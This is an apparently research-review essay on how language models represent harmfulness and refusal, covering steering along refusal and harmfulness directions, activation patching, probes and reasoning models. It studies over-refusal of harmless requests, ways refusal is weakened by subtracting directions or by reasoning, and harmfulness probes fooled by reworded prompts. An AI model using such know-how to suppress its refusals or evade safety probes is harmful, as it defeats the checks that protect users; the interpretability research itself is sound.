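The model probably uses the closing tokens both to gather evidence from the request and to carry a decision about the reply. Some of the support for the first role comes from Leong and colleagues, who trained probes at each layer and closing token of Llama 3 8B and applied them to harmful requests wrapped in longer text. When the model refused such a prompt, the last few closing tokens scored as mostly harmless in the early layers, then increasingly harmful through the middle layers, until they resembled those of plainly worded harmful requests. When the model accepted one, the harmfulness scores rose only modestly.

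That rise could reflect accumulating evidence of harm or a developing refusal. The probes were trained on harmful and harmless requests without separating out the model's mistakes, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhao and colleagues found that states at t_post-inst group by refusal, which favours the second explanation, at least at the last position.

A further test suggests that the last template token also carries information about harm. Leong and colleagues applied a layer-14 probe from that token to the first 50 tokens of the model's replies, where it distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones fairly accurately. The model was complying when it wrote the harmful replies, so a probe that detected only refusal should have missed them. Differences in topic between the two sets of replies may have helped the probe, but the result makes it unlikely that the states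 at the last template token contain only a refusal decision.

The patching results are the best evidence that the closing tokens carry a decision the model uses, because changing the information there changes the compliance score so much. A model can also reach that decision elsewhere, since Llama 2 and Qwen2 still refused more than 80% of harmful requests without the closing tokens.

A strong refusal signal at the template would give little evidence of which clause in the message about soup and burglary caused it. The refusal features that Yeo and colleagues identified are common to seven kinds of harm, so they probably can't be used to identify the burglary, let alone its position in the message. Researchers could trace the signal to its source by replacing the value vectors of the burglary clause alone, then those of the soup clause alone, and letting the closing tokens update each time.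 Leong and colleagues patched the whole request at once and held the template's vectors fixed, so their experiment could not distinguish one clause from another.

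## Steering experiments that test whether harmfulness and refusal are separate

Grouping prompts by their hidden states shows that the states differ, but not what the rest of the network does with the difference. Llama 3 refused the harmless question about severing one's employment, and refused harmless questions tended to resemble refused harmful requests at t_post-inst, the last template token. The hidden state there may encode a decision to refuse, or a mistaken judgement that the question is harmful, which then leads to the refusal. Zhao and colleagues raise the second possibility in a post about their paper. The groups at t_post-inst could still reflect harmfulness as the model judges it, because the labels record only whether a request is actually harmful.

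The way prompts group at t_inst raises a different problem, since a model may hold information about harm there without using it to decide whether to refuse. Steering can help with both problems because the researcher changes one thing and sees whether the output changes. If adding the harmfulness direction changes a model's answers about harm and adding the refusal direction does not, then the two directions do different things, regardless of how the prompts group.

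### Both directions cause refusals

Zhao and colleagues added either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states of harmless instructions that the models normally answer, one layer at a time. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals at layer 9 (94% of requests), and the refusal direction caused the most at layer 11 (all requests).

This would be expected if the model uses harmfulness to decide whether to refuse, since raising the harmfulness signal would then lead later layers to refuse. On Qwen2 and Llama 2, however, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, even at its best layer (around 13 in Qwen2 and 9 in Llama 2). Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harmfulness signal is sometimes not enough to make a model refuse. The strength of the push may also matter, because they added each direction at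 its full length without rescaling, and the same multiple can be too weak in one model and strong enough in another. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast in Llama 3, where a very strong push along a harm-recognition direction did not increase refusals.

On Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions both cause refusals, but their average cosine is only about 0.1, which suggests they are not versions of the same thing. Zhao and colleagues also measured the cosine between the refusal direction and the states of new requests, which averaged 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for accepted ones. The comparison is loose, because a direction is a difference between two averages and a state is not. If, for illustration, both directions had length 10, adding the harmfulness direction would move a state 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit along the refusal direction, a tenth as far as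 adding the refusal direction itself. That is probably too little to cause many refusals.

But the 0.1 figure comes from Llama 2, where harmfulness steering worked poorly, and the 94% comes from Llama 3. In Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions, compared by cosine, diverge most in the late layers, well after layers 9 and 11, where steering was most effective. The directions may overlap more at those earlier layers, so some of the 94% could come from a refusal component in the harmfulness direction.

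### The reply-inversion task

To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. They placed each request after "User wants to" and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. The correct answer is "No" for a request to kill the lights in a room and "Certainly" for a request to break into a house.

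A harmful request normally leads to a refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot", but in this task it should lead to an affirmative word. A direction that represents harmfulness should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", while a direction that represents only refusal should push it towards "No". The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.

| Request | Answer without steering | Effect of the harmfulness direction | Effect of the refusal direction |
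|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it shifts answers to "Certainly" | Adding it mostly leaves "No"; subtracting it tends to produce "Certainly" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it shifts answers to "No" | Subtracting it does not shift answers to "No" |

Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request did not produce "Certainly", and subtracting it from a harmful one did not produce "No", as they should have if the direction represented harmfulness. The researchers report the same pattern on Llama 3, and conclude that the refusal direction mainly carries surface signals of refusal while the harmfulness direction carries the concept of harm.

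### Why a push towards "yes" cannot explain it

Steering along the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly" in the inversion task and made Llama 3 refuse plain requests. Making the model treat a request as harmful accounts for both results, because a harmful request calls for "Certainly" in the inversion task and a refusal in the plain setting. If the direction only made the model more agreeable, it would also produce "Certainly", but the model should then be more willing to answer plain requests. A direction that only encouraged refusal would favour "No" in the inversion task.

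The argument depends on both effects appearing in the same model, and only Llama 3 of the three models showed both clearly. The paper's main inversion results come from Qwen2, where the direction caused far fewer refusals of plain requests, so it is harder to rule out that the direction was pushing that model towards agreement.

Another weakness is that the researchers scored the task by how often the reply contained "No", so a garbled reply would also count as a change of answer. They describe the model as switching to "Certainly", which suggests that garbled replies were not the main cause of the drop in "No". Still, the share of replies containing "Certainly" would be a safer measure.

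### The refusal direction and the word "No"

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker because the expected answer to a harmless request, "No", is also a word used to refuse. If the refusal direction made the request seem somewhat more harmful and also made "No" more likely, the second effect could hide the first, and the model would still answer "No".

The subtraction results support this concern. When the researchers subtracted the refusal direction, the model tended to answer "Certainly" to harmless requests, although the requests were no more dangerous than before. A preference for one word over the other would explain this and the refusal direction's other results in the table. The task therefore gives good evidence that the refusal direction affects the choice between declining and affirming, but much less evidence that it leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged.

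Changing the answer words would improve the test. In all four versions of the question that Zhao and colleagues used, "Certainly" stood for harmful and "No" for harmless. If the question were instead "Is this request safe?", steering along a harmfulness direction should push the model towards "No" rather than "Certainly", because the model would be treating the request as harmful. For the refusal direction, neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would be better, since neither is a natural way to decline.

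### Different tokens and different questions

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to just the tokens before the inversion question, so that it would alter only how the model represents the request. They added the refusal direction to every input token, including the question and the closing template tokens. The refusal direction could therefore directly change the state from which the model predicts its answer, while the harmfulness direction could affect that state only through attention.

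The researchers added the two directions to different tokens because the refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2's answers when they added it to the request's tokens alone. This result partly supports their claim that harmfulness and refusal are separate, since the harmfulness direction did change the answers when added to those same tokens. But they had computed the refusal direction from states at t_post-inst. A vector that distinguishes refused from accepted prompts there may have no comparable role at a word in the request, such as "lights", so its weak effect on the request's tokens doesn't show how it would affect a harmfulness signal elsewhere.

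The wording of the question also differed between models. Qwen2 was asked three separate questions: whether the prompt could cause harm, whether it encouraged wrongdoing, and whether it conflicted with ethical standards. Llama 3 was asked whether complying would be harmful. These questions are not equivalent, since a request can offend an ethical standard without harming anyone, so it is reassuring that Qwen2 behaved similarly on all three. Some adaptation was unavoidable, but the researchers looked for wording that worked on each model, and their results describe the models under that wording. Using a fixed set of questions, chosen in advance for every model, would show how often the effect fails to appear.

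### A rerun with mixed results

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* repeated the reply-inversion test on newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction flipped only 33% of the replies of Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model than any in the original study. This supports the claim that such a direction can change a model's answers about harm.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness direction initially flipped 23% of replies. A stricter test compared it with random directions of the same length, to check whether the effect came from disturbing the model in general. In that test, the harmfulness direction flipped none of the replies and moved them slightly towards the answer for a safe request. The paper therefore bases its causal claim only on Qwen.

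The failed rerun matters because the argument against a push towards "yes" depends on Llama 3. The rerun used a related model and a different procedure, so it doesn't refute the original result. But the inversion result has now failed to repeat in the model family with the strongest evidence that harmfulness leads to refusal.

### Refusal has more than one direction

Arditi and colleagues' single refusal direction made it natural to compare one vector for harmfulness with one for refusal, but later work has found many vectors that cause refusals. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them by optimisation, adjusting random vectors step by step until they controlled refusal with few side effects. They found cones of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

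A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative weights. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. The cones had up to five dimensions, but directions from the higher-dimensional cones controlled refusal less reliably, especially in small models. The researchers optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, so the cones may not capture the full variety of mechanisms behind refusal.

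In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used the more familiar method of subtracting averages, but did so separately for 11 kinds of prompt that a model may decline. Some were harmful, and others lacked necessary information, asked for something the model could not do, or treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of the resulting directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

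Steering along these directions had much the same effect on whether a model refused. The test set contained 200 prompts, half of which deserved a refusal, and was built so that the unsteered models refused 50% of each half. On Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% of the prompts that deserved one and at least 93% of those that did not. The steering was so strong that the model refused almost everything, which would make any effective directions look alike. Joad and colleagues found broadly the same trade-off at lower strengths, though the directions for prompts unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception on an older Qwen model, leaving refusal rates at about 50%.

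The directions produced different styles of refusal. Directions from requests that treated the model as a person led it to stress that it is not human, while directions from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Directions from some of the safety collections produced warnings about danger or illegality. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge and likewise found that both directions generally increased refusals but led to different stated reasons.

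These results weaken the argument based on the low cosine similarity on Llama 2. If two nearly perpendicular directions can both work as refusal directions, a cosine of 0.1 doesn't show that one of them represents something other than refusal. The case for a distinct harmfulness direction therefore has to depend on the inversion task.

Refusal directions may vary less for harmful requests alone. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the directions behind refusals of harmful requests were highly consistent across tasks, so one vector could serve for all of them. Joad and colleagues' results partly support this, since their safety directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for incomplete or impossible requests. A single direction may therefore be a fair approximation for safety refusals but a poor one for refusals in general.

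### A refusal direction that carries a reason

Directions taken at the closing tokens contain more than a decision to decline if they can change the reason a model gives for declining. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this with prompts that Gemma 2 9B already declined or deflected, to keep the decision fixed. The prompts asked the model about its own instructions, such as a request to reveal its safety guidelines. The researchers then added a direction computed at the last template token from harmful and ordinary requests.

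The model continued to refuse more than 80% of the time, but its wording changed. Terms about danger, harm and illegality rose with each increase in steering strength, from 2.55 per 100 tokens to 10.37 at the highest strength. Random directions of the same length gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The opposite experiment, which steered harmful requests with a direction taken from questions about the model itself, changed the wording much less.

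The direction therefore carries something related to harm, at the position where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. But it may only supply the words the model uses to explain refusals. When Khindkar and Povarova strengthened related features on ordinary questions, the model sometimes refused and called learning a language "potentially dangerous", which looks more like a stock explanation than a considered judgement. The samples were also very small, with ten prompts of each kind to compute the direction and ten to test it. Asking the steered model whether the request could cause harm, with neutral answer labels, would help show whether steering changes the model's judgement or only its wording.

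### How far "separate" holds

The evidence best supports the modest claim that harmfulness and refusal are distinguishable. Prompts group differently at t_inst and t_post-inst, and on Qwen2 the harmfulness and refusal directions affect answers about harm differently. Harmfulness directions also vary with the category of harm, and refusal directions vary with the reason for refusing, so neither signal is a single fixed vector.

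The harmfulness and refusal signals are distinguishable, but they usually rise and fall together. Separating them requires unusual prompts or an intervention.

The harmfulness and refusal signals are independent only if changing one leaves the other unchanged. A low cosine between their directions can't establish this. Suppose one direction is the first coordinate of a state and the other is the second, so the two are perpendicular. Adding (0, 2) to the state (3, 4) gives (3, 6), which leaves the first coordinate at 3. But if the next layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, the first becomes 6 instead of the 5 it would have been without the change.

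Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the usual one, intervened on each in turn, and saw the strength of the other change in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass only if intervening on either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the model's states unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that came close to passing, though each additional one had a weaker effect on refusal. The same test would be a good way to check whether harmfulness and refusal are independent.

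Llama 3 would probably fail a test that requires refusal to stay the same when harmfulness changes. If its harmfulness direction raises the model's assessment of harm, then the 94% refusal rate means that changing this assessment changes whether the model refuses, as it should in a safety-trained model.

Whether refusal also influences judgement seems to depend on the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared refusal with moral judgement (whether a model approves of a described action), which is related to harmfulness but broader. It took both directions from the same template token, avoiding the difference in position that complicates Zhao and colleagues' comparison. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.10 in Ai2's open model OLMo-3-7B and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. Both values are low, because states at that token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective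 dimensions, so even unrelated directions can have cosines of 0.4 or more.

An intervention that weakened refusal in OLMo-3 barely affected its moral judgements, which scored 0.73 and 0.75 in the two conditions. In Llama 3.1, a similar intervention lowered the accuracy of those judgements from 75% to about 60%, while random interventions of the same kind left it at about 75%. The judgements depended much more on refusal in Llama 3.1, even though its cosine was slightly lower than OLMo-3's.

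## How recognised harm becomes refusal across layers, training and reasoning

If harmfulness and refusal are distinguishable signals, some part of the model's computation has to turn the first into the second. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for that computation in 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model made from it by post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and decline harmful ones.

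### Measuring what each update adds

Attention and the MLP each add an update to the hidden state. To see which updates carry information about harm, Weng and colleagues train a linear probe on each one and report the probe's AUROC. They use 100 pairs of prompts from JailbreakBench, 70 for training and 30 for testing. Each pair contains a harmful request and a harmless one with a similar sentence structure. This matching removes many differences in length and style, but the two requests still differ in some words.

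For refusal, they estimate which word would come next if the model stopped partway through its layers. They take the hidden state at that point and apply the matrix that normally follows the last layer, which gives a score z to each token in the vocabulary. The Refusal Evidence Score, or RES, compares eight words typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", with eight typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here":

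RES = log(sum of e^z over refusal words) − log(sum of e^z over compliance words)

This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the refusal words are than the compliance words. The Refusal Writing Score, or RWS, is the change that one update makes:

RWS = RES after the update − RES before it

Suppose one list contained only "Sorry" and the other only "Sure". On a harmful prompt, an MLP update raises the score for "Sorry" from 2 to 5 and lowers the score for "Sure" from 3 to 2. RES goes from −1 to 3, so the RWS is 4, and "Sorry" goes from about a third as likely as "Sure" to about 20 times as likely. On the harmless counterpart, the same MLP raises RES from −2 to −1.5, so the RWS is 0.5. The difference between the two RWS values, 3.5, is the harm-selective part. Weng and colleagues average this difference over prompts and add it up across layers. An MLP that raised RES by the same amount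 on every prompt would get zero.

### Early attention and late MLPs

Averaged over layers, probes detected harmfulness better from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models, with the largest gap in the early layers. Early attention updates also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the hidden state, while MLP updates left them about as separable or slightly less so. In all 18 instruct models, however, the MLPs added more harm-selective refusal than attention did, with their largest contributions near the end of the network.

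Weng and colleagues read the instruct models' activations just before the first word of the reply, at a template token whose embedding is the same for every prompt. Information about the request can reach that position only through attention, so the architecture guarantees one part of the harmfulness result, that attention comes first. The more informative findings are how early the harmful prompts become separable and how little the MLPs add to that separation.

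The finding that refusal is written in late layers also depends on the measure. RES applies the final layer's matrix to every layer, so it detects refusal only once the state favours particular opening words. A middle layer could encode a decision to refuse in a form that this matrix does not convert into "Sorry". On Llama 3, Zhao and colleagues' steering worked best at layers 9 and 11 of 32, well before the last quarter of the network. The late MLPs may therefore be converting an earlier decision into words.

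### Harm scores from layer to layer

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tracks a harmfulness score through the layers at the prompt's last token. The score at each layer is the cosine between the hidden state and a direction fitted by linear discriminant analysis. This method takes the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts and gives less weight to dimensions in which prompts of the same kind vary widely. For example, if the difference is (3, 4), the variances within each group are 1 and 4, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, the direction is (3/1, 4/4) = (3, 1).

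In Llama-3.1-8B, scores for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose to roughly 0.4 or more in the late layers. Scores for harmless prompts stayed near zero throughout. For plain harmful requests, the score increased at only 79% of the steps between layers, compared with 49% for harmless prompts, although the paper calls the rise monotonic. The first clear signal came at about layer 9 for violence, 14 for direct harmful requests and 19 for social stereotypes.

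A layer can score near zero and still carry information about harm. If harmful prompts all scored 0.02 and harmless ones all scored −0.02, a classifier could separate them perfectly. The flat early scores are therefore compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that early attention makes harm readable. Mohammad and Bayazıt fit a new direction at every layer, so the later rise in scores doesn't show that a single quantity builds up.

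Their explanation for the rise also confuses progress through the text with progress through the layers. The earliest signal, at about layer 7, came from harmful requests wrapped in longer text, and they attribute its steady growth to the harmful intent becoming clear gradually in these prompts. But the intent becomes clear over the course of the text, and at the last token the model has access to the entire prompt from the first layer onwards.

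Tracking the scores through the layers also adds little to detection. On OLMo 2 7B, a classifier that used the whole sequence of scores reached an F1 of 89.3, and one that used only the final layer reached 87.8. F1, given here out of 100, falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. The method still reached 79.9 with random directions in place of the fitted ones, so much of its accuracy comes from differences between the prompts that show up along almost any direction.

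### Swapping attention and restoring MLPs

Early attention could make harm readable and late MLPs could write refusal without the second depending on the first. To test for a link, Weng and colleagues ran a harmless prompt but replaced its attention updates in a few layers with those from the matching harmful prompt. They did this only at the position just before the reply. In a second run they kept the swapped attention but reset the MLP updates in selected later layers to their values from the unmodified harmless prompt. If the attention updates affect refusal through those MLPs, the reset should cancel much of the effect:

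share blocked = (RES with swap − RES with swap and reset) / (RES with swap − RES unmodified)

If the unmodified prompt has an RES of −4, the swap raises it to 1 and the reset lowers it to −3, then the reset removes 4 of the 5 points the swap added, so the share blocked is 80%. The table gives results for models answering without a reasoning stage. The last three columns count refusals among 100 harmless prompts.

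| Model | Share blocked | Unmodified | With swap | With swap and reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82% | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Under 20% | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, the swap made harmless prompts look more like ones to refuse, and resetting the MLPs undid most of the change. The swap did not increase refusals in Qwen3.5-9B.

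A control experiment on the first three models supports a specific role for the MLPs. The researchers reset either the MLP updates or the attention updates at the same later layers, using prompts that had not been used to choose those layers. Resetting the MLP updates removed 27% to 83% of the effect, while resetting the attention updates removed at most 19% and increased the effect in two of the models.

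The exact layers matter less in Gemma 4 than in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma 4, MLPs picked at random from the later layers blocked 74% of the effect, nearly as much as the selected ones. In Qwen3-8B, the random choice blocked 30%, less than half as much. The swap also had less effect on refusals when the models reasoned first, raising them only from 7 to 9 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 9 in Gemma 4.

It is unclear what the swapped attention carries. If refusal forms on the closing template tokens, as in the template-anchored account, attention at the last position may collect a refusal signal that already exists there. The models refused most of the harmful prompts in this experiment, so the swap did not separate harm from refusal. The test is good evidence that later MLPs turn something supplied by attention into refusal words, but weaker evidence that this something is the recognition of harm.

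### What post-training changes

Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of base and post-trained models, which let them test whether post-training teaches a model to recognise harm or to act on it. Probes already detected harmfulness in the base models, and their AUROC did not systematically rise after post-training. The MLPs' contribution to refusal increased in all 18 pairs, while attention's contribution increased in only 12.

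After post-training, the MLPs also push harmful prompts towards refusal more consistently. In a typical base model, some MLPs push towards refusal and others push away from it, and the negative contributions cancel 78% of the positive ones. After post-training, they cancel 32%. To check that the MLPs weren't just making larger changes of every kind, the researchers compared the refusal and compliance words with 16 sets of random control words. The positive contributions were 1.1 times as large for the refusal and compliance words as for the controls in base models, and 4.2 times as large in instruct models.

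Post-training also appeared to move the writing towards the end of the network. The final quarter of the layers produced a median of 23% of positive MLP writing in base models, close to the 25% expected from an even spread, and 64% in instruct models.

However, the researchers put the prompts inside a chat template only for the instruct models. They read these models just before the answer, and the base models at the prompt's final token. Some of the difference between base and instruct models could come from the template, which clearly signals to an instruct model that a reply comes next.

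Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on six pairs of models, giving both models in each pair identical text. They put the request after a plain heading, ended the prompt with "Assistant response:", and took the measurement at the final colon.

| Pair | MLP refusal writing, base | MLP refusal writing, instruct | Share in final quarter, base | Share in final quarter, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
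| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Refusal writing still increased in all six pairs, though only slightly in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 2. It shifted to the final quarter of the layers in only two pairs. There is therefore good evidence that post-training strengthens refusal writing, but the shift to the last layers seems to depend heavily on the input format. The check measured only writing, so the claim that post-training leaves harm about as readable as before still rests on the comparison with different inputs.

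### Harmfulness directions during OLMo 3's training

Maruyama and Pace studied when a usable harmfulness direction develops by examining 39 checkpoints, or saved versions, of Ai2's OLMo 3 7B, from near the start of training to the finished instruct model. Comparing a model only before and after post-training cannot show this timing. At layer 15 of each checkpoint, they computed difference-of-means directions for seven categories of harmful prompt, such as violence and privacy violations, using Alpaca as the harmless comparison set. Their report is exploratory, and the forum LessWrong rejected it automatically, so its results call for more caution than those of a reviewed paper.

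Near the start of training, the directions already separated harmful from harmless test prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9. Maruyama and Pace attribute this to vocabulary, since a few telltale words can separate the two groups before a model has learned what they mean. When they had another model reword the test prompts, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The AUROC on reworded prompts then rose during training, with sudden jumps, and was high in the post-trained versions.

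This complicates the finding that base models already recognise harm. A base model's high AUROC may partly reflect words in the prompts, and a measure that starts near its maximum cannot rise much during post-training. Weng and colleagues' matched pairs reduce this problem but do not remove it.

The directions changed gradually during most of pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. They then shifted sharply in the first stage of post-training, when the model learns from example conversations. All seven categories changed in much the same way, which suggests a general reorganisation of the hidden states more than a new understanding of any one kind of harm. The categories remained distinct, and the direction for privacy violations stayed furthest from the others.

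Maruyama and Pace then added directions from six checkpoints to the hidden states of the finished instruct model. Without steering, the model refused about 32% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the output incoherent or had no reliable effect on refusal. Directions from late pretraining increased refusals modestly, and those from post-training increased them strongly, even at low steering strength.

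This fits the idea that post-training strengthens the link from harm to refusal. A simpler explanation is that a direction computed in the base model no longer represents the same thing in the instruct model, because the hidden states reorganise at the start of post-training. Steering each checkpoint with its own direction would help distinguish the two explanations, although early checkpoints may not be coherent enough to refuse.

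Recognition and refusal can also change separately after post-training: Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal almost unchanged after narrow fine-tuning that weakened refusal.

### Refusal after a stretch of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, using special tokens to mark where the reasoning begins and ends. Hundreds of tokens may therefore separate the request from the answer. Weng and colleagues measured six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at the start of the assistant's turn, at the start of the reasoning, at three points within the reasoning, and just before the answer.

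Probes could detect harmfulness at all six positions. AUROC dipped during the reasoning and recovered at the answer, possibly because the states in between also have to hold details of the task. MLP refusal writing stayed low at all three points within the reasoning, then jumped to a median RES of 16.76 just before the answer. RES is a logarithm, so the MLPs raised the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word about 19 million times as much for harmful prompts as for harmless ones. With reasoning switched off, the median was 13.94, so the models did not need to reason first to produce this effect.

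The measure would probably show this pattern even if the model decided earlier. A model is unlikely to write either "Sorry" or "Sure" in the middle of its reasoning, so it could decide to refuse without making either word more likely. Weng and colleagues still found the jump when they tried three other word lists on two of the Qwen3 models, but those lists were also drawn from the openings of answers. The result shows where refusal affects the answer's wording, and the decision may come earlier.

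Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal from a model's last-layer states, without relying on the next word. They applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In models that did poorly on safety tests, including some versions of DeepSeek-R1, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the tokens that close the reasoning. Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4, which did better on the tests, showed little or no drop.

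| Measure | During the reasoning | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues' harmfulness probe | Above chance, but weaker | Stronger again |
| Weng and colleagues' MLP refusal writing | Low | Rises sharply |
| Yin and colleagues' refusal probe, less safe models | High | Drops sharply |
| Yin and colleagues' refusal probe, safer models | High | Little or no drop |

The rise in one study and the drop in the other need not conflict, because they come mostly from models that behave differently. Evidence of refusal should rise just before the answer in a model that goes on to refuse and fall in one that goes on to comply. In both studies, the largest change comes within a few tokens of the answer.

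The high scores during the reasoning could reflect recognition of harm or, as Yin and colleagues believe, an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. They trained the probe on refusals of harmful AdvBench requests and answers to ordinary conversations, so its labels do not separate refusal from harm. The probe may respond to harm in the middle of the reasoning and to the coming reply at the end, much as Zhao and colleagues found different groupings at t_inst and t_post-inst. In that case, the less safe models would have recognised the harm without forming an intention to refuse.

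One experiment gives some support to the idea of suppression. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the models answer at once, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. Evidently the models could refuse without the full reasoning, and further reasoning made refusal less likely. A more direct test would be to apply the probe to harmless prompts that a reasoning model refuses. High scores throughout the reasoning would suggest that the probe had been tracking refusal, while low scores until the final tokens would suggest that it had been tracking harm.

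## What harmfulness probes respond to

A probe learns whatever best separates its two groups of training prompts, which may be harm, certain words or a certain style. What it learns also depends partly on how the researcher collected the hidden states. A probe that seems to locate harmfulness in a prompt may therefore be locating alarming words. For example, a probe that responded only to "break into" would still point to the burglary clause in the soup message.

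### Alarming words and familiar phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on the last-layer state of the prompt's final token, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections. But a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences usually exceeded 95%, so wording alone could explain most of the probes' success.

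The researchers then had GPT-4o replace dangerous words with harmless ones while keeping the form of the prompts, which turned "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". In a second step, GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the harmful collection. The table gives the share of AdvBench prompts that the probes flagged as harmful at each stage.

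| Model | Original harmful request | Harmless words, same phrasing | Harmless words, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The probes still flagged about three quarters of the requests after the harmful content was removed, so the phrasing alone was often enough to trigger them. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's alarming but harmless prompts.

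The study does not include harmful requests in the new phrasing. If the probes had flagged those too, they would have been responding to content as well as phrasing. The substitutions also produced some odd text, because GPT-4o had instructions to choose words that sound like the originals, with "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money". The rewording may have fixed this odd text, which would partly explain the drop between the last two columns.

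Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to capture it. However, they asked about ordinary prompts and unaltered harmful ones, which are easy to tell apart by their words. Asking about the bread request would have been a better test.

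### A misplaced threshold

Probes trained on one collection of harmful prompts often failed on another. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 1.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and none of those in HarmBench. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports nearly the opposite, with an average AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which were held out of training. Its directions were computed from 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

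The two studies used different models and training prompts, but some of the disagreement may come from what they measured. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can be low either because the probe no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones or because the threshold is in the wrong place. For example, if a probe flags any prompt that scores above 0, and on new data every harmful prompt scores −1 and every harmless one scores −3, the probe flags nothing. Its accuracy on the harmful prompts is zero, but its AUROC is 1 because it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

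A high AUROC on new prompt collections doesn't show what a probe detects, because those collections may share vocabulary with the training prompts. *Harmful Intent* also tested its directions against XSTest's harmless prompts, but the harmful prompts in that comparison came from other collections, so style could still separate the two groups even though both contained alarming words.

### Comparisons with the text alone

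XSTest provides a closer match because it also contains harmful prompts with the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" alongside "How can I kill a Python process?" *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It tested each probe on a type of prompt left out of its training, together with that type's harmful counterpart. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier.

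On a second set of prompts, taken mainly from the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, the probes' advantage over the text classifiers ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. They had evidently learned something beyond the cues the text classifiers used, but part of it was how harmful a prompt sounds.

Outperforming a word-count classifier is only weak evidence that a probe detects the model's assessment of harm. The classifier has no information about what words mean, so if "process" never appeared in its training data, it can't identify killing a process as safer than killing a person. A language model's hidden states reflect general knowledge of that kind, whether or not the model has assessed the request for harm.

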